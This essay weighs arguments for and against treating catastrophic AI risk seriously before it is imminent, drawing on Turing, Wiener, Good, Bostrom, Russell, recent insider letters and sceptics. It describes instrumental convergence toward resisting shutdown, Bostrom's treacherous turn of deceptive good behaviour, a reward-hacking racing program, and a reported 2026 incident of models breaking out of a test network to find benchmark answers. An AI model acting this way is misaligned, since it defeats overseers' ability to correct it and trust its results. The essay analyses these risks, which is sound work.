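# Arguments for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously before it is imminent, and the costs of dismissing it

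## What it means to take a risk seriously before it is imminent

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes, or enables people to cause, harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions. Computer scientists have argued for decades about whether to work on this risk before anyone has built a system that poses it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought the work could wait. He said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in October 2019. He imagined a large asteroid on course to hit Earth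 in 2069 and asked whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start on a defence.

### Catastrophic and existential harm

"Catastrophic" covers a wide range. An engineered disease that killed fifty million people would count, and so would an attack on power grids that left a large country without a working government. Existential risk is the extreme end of that range, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as losses of this kind. Survivors of the disease could rebuild, but no later generation could recover from an existential catastrophe.

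People on both sides of the argument mix up different kinds of risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. In her book *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without distinguishing them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, who warns about these risks, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in his article "AI and Catastrophic Risk".

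Newer statements are no more precise. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and reasonably asked which outcomes count as similarly bad. Ord's list is one answer. Swoboda and colleagues would rather reserve "existential" for extinction alone, since most of the current debate is about extinction. That definition is simpler, but it excludes a case that worries some of the people closest to the technology, in which humans survive but never regain control of their future. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, seems to have meant something like this when he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

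In a September 2026 interview reported in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, Ng used the title's phrase to dismiss fears of human extinction, but he also agreed that AI carries real risks, including from its skill at hacking. Anyone who treats "existential" and "catastrophic" as the same idea will wrongly conclude that he denied every large danger. The same confusion can lead people to overstate the risk of extinction, because good evidence that AI could help a terrorist kill a million people is not yet evidence that it could end the species.

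### Two routes to catastrophe

People could deliberately use AI to do enormous harm, and biological and chemical weapons cause the most concern. Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI could make these weapons easier to get. First, it can help design them. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a system built to propose medicinal molecules could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Second, it can let more people make them, because amateurs can learn from a language model what used to take years of training, while the price of made-to-order genes keeps falling. Someone still has to synthesise the agent, keep it stable and release it, and a chatbot's advice covers only part of that. Even so, Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic, the company behind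 the Claude models, had blocked attempts to use them for research that could have led to biological weapons.

AI systems could also cause a catastrophe while pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. The argument for this goes in steps:

1. Developers give a system an objective, and it is very hard to write down everything they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a program that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, on the assumption that points meant winning. It learned to go round in circles picking up points and did not try to finish the race.
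2. Some intermediate goals help with almost any objective. More resources help, and so does staying switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this instrumental convergence. Russell stresses that it needs no survival instinct: a machine that is off cannot complete its task, so a sufficiently good plan for completing the task includes not being off.
3. When developers notice that the objective was wrong and try to change it or shut the system down, they are therefore working against the system's own plan.
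4. If the system is by then far more capable than they are, they lose. One way it might get that far ahead is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still.

Each step has its doubters. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that AI will have no drive for self-preservation unless somebody builds it in. Russell replies that any objective somebody builds in brings that drive with it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks it impossible that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal and yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program may understand the trouble perfectly well, but that this changes nothing if its objective leaves the trouble out. The central disagreement seems to be whether a very capable system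 that understands what people value will therefore act on it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute believes that a superintelligent system would care about human values. Russell's argument assumes a machine that optimises a single fixed objective, and how well that describes today's language models is an open question. The racing program shows that step 1 happens in a small system, where the worst outcome is a lost race, but it provides no evidence about step 4.

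Deliberate misuse requires a fairly capable AI and a malicious person, but not an AI that has goals or is cleverer than its users. This is why some people accept the danger of misuse but reject the danger of AI escaping human control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI may soon act on motives of its own, but accepts that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with it. The remedies also differ. Restricting who may use a model helps against a would-be poisoner, but not against a system that slips out of control inside its developer's own data centre. So "how likely is an AI catastrophe?" is at least two questions, and their answers may differ widely.

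### How likely, how soon, and what to do now

Even for a single route, people who argue about AI risk tend to run three questions together: how likely the harm is, how soon it could come, and what anyone should do about it today. Ng answered all three in his remarks to Splinter. He said AI might turn evil some day, although he saw no realistic path there from the software of the time. He thought this was perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively now. He refused to work on the problem mainly because he saw no productive way to do so while the danger was so distant. He did not call the danger impossible or want to stop others from looking into it. Fortune (2016) quoted him as having no objection to committees on the subject, so long as he did not have to sit on one.

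The questions are worth separating because different evidence bears on each. Estimates of the likelihood of harm depend on arguments like the four steps above and on how good developers get at controlling what they build. Timing depends on how fast the systems improve, which people can measure roughly. What to do now depends on what a measure costs, whether it would work, and whether someone could do it just as well in ten years. Probability alone does not settle this last question. There may be nothing useful to do yet about a likely harm, and precautions can make sense against an unlikely one, just as it makes sense to own a smoke detector even though most houses never burn down. Someone could also expect a disaster within five years and still oppose a particular law meant to prevent it because they think the law would not help.

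The Brookings essay from July 2025 treated catastrophic AI risk as remote and not soon, but still supported some preparation. It argued that AI companies were not close to a system that could threaten humanity, and that simply making models bigger had begun to bring smaller gains. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people in every area. It approved of policymakers' turn away from existential risk and urged them to spend most of their time and energy on more urgent problems. But it also held that research on misalignment, the gap between what developers want from a system and what the system does, "can and should continue", partly because work on today's faults might give clues to the distant danger.

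This is modest preparation, and a sceptic could fairly say that it hardly counts, because the faults of present systems would justify the same research even if nobody had ever thought of extinction. But unlike bolder recommendations, this one did not depend on the essay's forecast, so it can still be sound if the forecast is wrong.

### Expected loss and the two kinds of error

Early attention means research, rules or spending directed at a danger before any system able to cause it exists. It requires sacrifices now to reduce a harm that may never come. To judge whether this is worthwhile, people must compare a large, unlikely harm with a smaller, certain one. They usually do so by calculating expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

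Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking in the next ten years and would kill 10 million people if it did. (These figures are invented and are not estimates of AI risk.) Its expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 deaths. Suppose a second hazard is certain to kill 4,000 people over the same ten years. On this measure the first hazard is two and a half times as bad, even though it will almost certainly not strike in that time. Halving the first hazard's probability would save 5,000 lives in expectation, more than eliminating the second hazard would.

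Benthall uses a more detailed version, R = H × E × V, in which hazard is the probability of the event, exposure is the value of what is in its path, and vulnerability is the share of that value the event would destroy. The 10 million deaths might come from 40 million people exposed to a disease that kills one in four of them. A treatment that cut the death rate to one in eight would halve the expected loss without changing the chance of an outbreak. Separating the factors makes it easier to see where a precaution would act. It also makes it harder to be vague about the risk, and vagueness is Benthall's main complaint. Nobody could assign a probability to "AI" by itself as a hazard, but someone might be able to assign one to a pathogen engineered with the help of a language model.

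None of this shows in advance whether a particular danger is real, so people can err by ignoring a real danger (a missed alarm) or by acting on one that isn't real (a false alarm). Ng has long thought that AI is a false alarm. In a short Quora answer, republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom" when they should be thinking about people losing their jobs. False alarms do divert resources in this way, and whoever raises them may find it harder to get a hearing the next time. A missed alarm results in the harm itself, and if that harm is existential, there is no later chance to correct the mistake. Anyone who demands less evidence before acting will miss fewer real dangers but act on more false alarms.

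### How close the danger is in late 2026

Taking a risk seriously before it is imminent assumes that some time is left, and by late 2026 people disagreed about how much. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. On 5 November 2026 the research nonprofit METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of help from AI, though human researchers remained in control of the process. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's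 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. OpenAI's own figures, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes as richer, showed only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

Russell now thinks that general intelligence is one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. Ng has not changed his view. In NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he attributed even that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the code-hosting platform Hugging Face to "engineering problems to be solved". Mother Jones found that most people who fear an AI takeover still expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

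## Who has warned about advanced AI, and the reasons they gave

In 1951, when the world had only a handful of electronic computers, Alan Turing predicted that machines would one day take control from people. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter warning that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could control. People who gave warnings between those dates relied on five main reasons. Most of these reasons are older than the companies that now repeat them, which is some evidence against critics' claim that the companies made the danger up.

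### The wrong goal

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in the journal *Science* in 1960 that people often fail to tell a machine what they really want. One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may choose a strategy that scores well but ruins the country. Wiener added that the machine might act too fast for its owners to step in once they saw the mistake.

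Stuart Russell is the best-known defender of this argument today. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes giving up fixed objectives and building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, because such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks a lot like Wiener's war game. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the test network, gained the privileges to reach a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the benchmark. Nobody had asked them to break into anything outside the test. For this evaluation, OpenAI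 had weakened the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the incident is poor evidence of how the versions that customers use would behave. It better supports Wiener's point, because the models pursued the score and ignored limits that their makers had taken for granted.

### Improvement that outruns control

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described the intelligence explosion in 1965, though warning people was not his main aim. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. Such a machine would outdo people at every intellectual task, so it would be the last thing they needed to invent, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Decades later, Good wrote that he suspected the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

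Good's argument depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Once a machine is twice as good at research, progress speeds up if the next doubling is no harder than the last, but slows down if it is four times as hard, even though machines are doing the work. Good could not know which was true of AI, and nobody has settled the question since.

People at the AI companies now treat self-improving AI as a practical matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. If the trend holds, in 2027 AI could manage tasks that take a person weeks. Research is easier to hand over to AI that can do longer tasks, though this is not itself self-improvement. METR's finding that AI had already sped up Anthropic's work is more direct evidence. Big Technology,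 a technology newsletter, is right that self-improving AI remains "a research goal, and not an inevitability".

### Control that nobody can recover

Turing gave his warning in a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain why people could not take it back.

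In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why an AI system with goals its makers would reject might behave well at first. While the system is weak, its makers can correct it or shut it down, so it does best by behaving well. Once it is strong enough to stop them, it no longer has that reason to behave well. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. It would make testing much less useful, because a system with good goals and one that was waiting until it was stronger would both pass. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but the first clear sign of this fault could come too late to fix it.

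Some optimists reply that people will get more than one chance. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports two of their arguments. The first is that people adjusted in time to earlier dangers such as the Y2K bug. The second is that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, which would give governments a chance to intervene. The second argument is weaker against an AI that can persuade or pay people to help it, and it would weaken further if robots became common. The first assumes that small accidents will reveal the danger of AI first. The Hugging Face attack did reveal it this way, but Bostrom worries about systems capable enough to hide the fault.

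### Competition, and too little work on protection

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled mathematically how a careful AI developer may lose to a careless one. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, disaster can become more likely when more teams join the race or when teams can see each other's progress.

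Many people who work at the companies now say the companies are in such a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma because each does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July 2026 letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

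Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that competition can push companies to cut corners, but he thinks it can also make them safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those rivals then became much more interested in the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that to lead on safety, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which encourages its rivals to race too. Both effects could be real, but Amodei's evidence is his own account of hiring, which does little to show which effect is larger.

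In 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek joined Russell in complaining that hardly anyone was preparing for advanced AI. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they imagined a message from an advanced alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would just reply "call us when you get here", they wrote, but people were treating AI in roughly that way. They named only four institutes doing serious research on the problem, all non-profit.

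The original complaint about a shortage of institutes is out of date, because the leading AI companies now employ their own safety teams. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not on track to have one. The complaint now is that protection is falling behind, which is harder to measure.

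### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the work that made modern AI possible. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun. Neither was known for warning about AI until 2023.

Hinton left his job at Google that May so he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had long assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. The language models of 2023 made him doubt this, because they had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain yet held far more general knowledge than any one person. Thousands of copies of a model can also train on different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all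 of them learned, while people have to explain what they know to each other in words. Turing had imagined machines sharpening each other's wits, and Hinton could now describe how something similar worked.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After seeing what the new models could do, he thought it might take between a few years and a couple of decades. He has written that he found it emotionally hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous.

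Both men changed their views because of evidence, even though professional pride gave them a reason not to. This makes their warnings more persuasive than the same warnings from people who had always been worried. But the evidence was mostly about how capable the systems were and how soon they might match people, and much less about whether such systems would turn against anyone. LeCun remained unconvinced after seeing the same models.

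In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a leap. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes Garrison Lovely's interviews after the release with 20 people who work on AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Most said that their forecasts had lengthened slightly but that they were as committed as before. Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence". That is true of his own argument, which would still hold for a machine built a century from now. It fits Hinton and Bengio less well, because shorter forecasts were a large part of what had alarmed them, so a surprising failure should lower their concern at least a little.

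### What the joint statements ask for

Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. The signatories said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. The statement contained no argument and proposed no measures, which made it easy for people with different views to sign. But it showed that leading researchers took seriously a fear many people had associated with science fiction.

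The statement of October 2025 was much more demanding. Its signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable. They warned of lost livelihoods, lost liberties, loss of human control and possible extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, later counted almost 65,000. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The list is good evidence that the worry crosses political lines, but weaker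 evidence about the technology, because most of the signatories had no special knowledge of AI.

Employees of AI companies wrote the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. One version carries 1,171 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI research.

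The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger, which helped the letter attract so many names. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The letter therefore shows that many insiders take very rapid progress seriously, but not that all of its more than one thousand signatories predict extinction.

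### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts had more than 150 million views within two days.

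Coxon's reasons were mostly about competition and who should decide. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build advanced AI first. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business taking. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on them, though he did not dismiss it as fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes.

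Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He said he considered the risk from present models low, but worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI improved itself.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. The attack caused little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

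1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to check that everyone complies.

Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. Researchers could not have used the extra time well, he argues, because the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He still signed the extinction statement that year, which was consistent with his view of a pause, since someone can believe in a danger and think a particular remedy is premature.

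Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposed slowdown, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times had some basis for this description. Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

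### What a warning is worth as evidence

People who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders do not. When many of these people say that the systems may become extremely dangerous, outsiders have a reason to raise their estimate of the danger. This argument from expertise is sensible, and most people reason the same way when they believe doctors who say that smoking causes cancer.

How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely people are to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. To use invented figures, suppose an expert is three times as likely to warn of a danger when it is real, and someone starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that it is. One warning moves the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a chance of about 3%. Warnings from five experts who reached their views independently would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the chance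 to about 71%. But if four of the five had taken the fifth one's word for it, the chance would stay at about 3%. The three main objections to the argument from expertise all concern these numbers.

**AI companies that warn of danger profit when their products seem powerful.** Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. A company may also hope for rules that would burden smaller rivals more. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. If companies would give the same warnings whether or not there was a danger, the warnings are not evidence of danger.

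Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products, makes this case using the timing of events. In 2019, when Amodei led OpenAI's research team, the company held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release in full. In September 2026, Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he published a second essay about slowing down. The blog also cites a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which was much weaker than the proposals in Amodei's essays. Under the bill, a court could halt a model only if there was an immediate danger that it would do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

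The draft bill is better evidence than the timing of the warnings, since it suggests that Anthropic wanted less from lawmakers in private than Amodei asked for in public. A company that releases a model or raises money every few weeks will be close to one of these events whenever it publishes anything, and the blog's author admits he cannot show that anyone timed the warnings.

*Big Technology* argues that talk of extinction would be terrible marketing, because it leads politicians to call for pauses and hearings just when AI companies need to grow. This seems right about sales, but a company might accept some bad publicity in return for rules that suit it. The history of the warnings is better evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, though they may exploit it. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote, and Hawking's group made its complaint before OpenAI or Anthropic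 existed.

People who warn about AI often choose to work together. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices. An Anthropic employee who fears AI may have brought that fear to the job and learned nothing there that would justify it. Many of the people giving warnings have also read the same books and worked with the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. Counting signatures on a letter makes the problem worse, because the list leaves out everyone who read the letter and declined to sign.

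This objection makes the number of people warning about AI weaker evidence, but it does not apply equally to everyone. Hinton and Bengio spent decades in the field, on research unrelated to safety, before they came to share the fear. Their change of mind may be stronger evidence than several hundred signatures from people who entered the field already worried. Hinton also seems to think it matters who is speaking. He told Lovely that the biggest recent change was that people who are "hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous.

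**Other experts disagree.** Ng, LeCun and Brooks are as well qualified as most of the people who have given warnings. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of a BBC report, says that some current and former staff of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind laughed at Coxon's warning. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon thought the alarm was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that led to people's deaths.

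Anyone who trusts expert warnings has to count expert doubts as well, but the doubts do not fully offset the warnings. Fraser denies that catastrophe is inevitable, and Hubinger could agree with him while still putting the chance above 10%. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years, told the BBC that some of the laughter came from people who had heard the idea many times before, but hearing an idea often is no reason to think it false. When experts split between "unlikely" and "perhaps one in ten", an outsider can reasonably call the danger uncertain but has no grounds for ignoring it. Surveys of larger groups of researchers give a better idea of how opinion divides.

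### Costly warnings

Defenders of the warners often answer the first objection by pointing to what some of them have given up. A cynic can sign a letter as easily as a believer can, but fewer cynics would give up a fortune. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on what employers can learn about job applicants from their degrees.

Sounding the alarm can bring a person benefits such as fame or a new job, whether or not they believe in the danger. A believer also values having told the truth or perhaps helped to prevent a disaster. A cynic will speak only if the first kind of benefit outweighs what they lose by speaking, while a believer will speak if both kinds together outweigh the loss. So speaking out distinguishes believers from cynics only when the speaker loses more than a cynic would gain but less than a believer would.

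Coxon's resignation may well meet this test. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and he said he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign an agreement restricting what he could say, according to NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species*. But Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI companies. These prospects raise B by an amount that outsiders cannot determine.

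A resignation can also involve less sacrifice than it appears to. Jan Leike may have been entirely sincere when he left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he now works at Anthropic, another leading AI company.

For companies, the equivalent act is to delay a product. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on security and safety, although smaller research projects continued.

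WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, before the shares began trading, so investors could already have taken it into account.

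A more serious doubt is that Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was delaying the work to protect its models from theft, which any company would want to do whether or not it feared a catastrophe. Outsiders also cannot check the original schedule. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June looks like a stronger signal, because Amodei believes the company lost a good part of its several-month lead as a result, though that is his own estimate.

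The thousands of employees who have kept their jobs may not be very worried, but some may believe they can do more good from inside, and others may be afraid to speak. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In a workforce of thousands, a few people would probably resign in alarm every year even if the danger were imaginary.

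When people make sacrifices to give a warning, this shows only that they believe it. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they wrongly expected the world to end that October.

Insiders are more reliable about their own companies than about what a superintelligence would do. Hubinger is in a good position to know that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he has little reason to invent something so embarrassing to his employer. Coxon could see whether colleagues who sounded calm in public were frightened in private. But neither has observed a superintelligence, because none exists. Hubinger reached his figure of more than 10% by reasoning from arguments that people outside the companies can examine too.

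## Dismissing a risk and doubting it for good reasons

Some people have concluded that the danger is small after working through arguments like Hubinger's, while others have concluded this without looking at the arguments. Dismissal means setting a risk aside without estimating its probability or answering the argument for it. Reasoned doubt is a low estimate of the risk that rests on an argument and could change with evidence. To tell which of these a sceptical statement reflects, it helps to ask whether the speaker gives an estimate, even a rough one, answers the argument for the danger, and says what would change their mind.

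### Trying the test on both sides

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he could not categorically rule out AI wiping out humanity, but he thought it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. That is an estimate, even without a precise figure. He also called AI extinction "a made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of films. This is a dismissal, because the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true, and Wiener's reasons had nothing to do with films. Since Kaplan did both in one interview, the test works better when applied to individual statements than to people.

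Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, compares the warnings to a science fiction blockbuster and doubts that the industry is a trustworthy source. Ball holds that the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed, not about the probabilities. They may well be right that journalists defer too much to people in the industry, but these arguments don't establish whether a capable system with the wrong objective would resist correction.

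Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who now hosts an AI podcast, put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in a debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, although he expects AI to start improving itself within a year. Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face attack could change his mind. Narayanan said he expected far crazier things to happen and still ruled out doom. Because evidence multiplies the odds a person starts with, no amount of it can persuade someone who starts at zero, though enough could persuade someone who starts at one in a million.

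Confident predictions of doom can fail in the same way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe. Yampolskiy could revise it, but even to reach 50% he would need evidence 99 times as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are nearly as sure in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with them that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, but faults them for leaving other assumptions their case needs unstated and undefended. The reviewer could not show that those assumptions were false.

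Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. They have an interest in the matter because they run an AI company, Mechanize. But their complaint deserves an answer, because someone who fears Bostrom's treacherous turn could treat any misbehavior by a model as confirmation and dismiss good behavior as deception.

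If a bad test result would raise someone's estimate of a risk, probability theory requires a clean result to lower it. Their estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, would raise it to 40% if a test caught a model scheming, and thinks there is a 25% chance of that result. A clean result then has to lower their estimate to about 13%, because 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 13.3% comes to 20%. The drop may be small if the model might be hiding something, but the estimate still has to fall.

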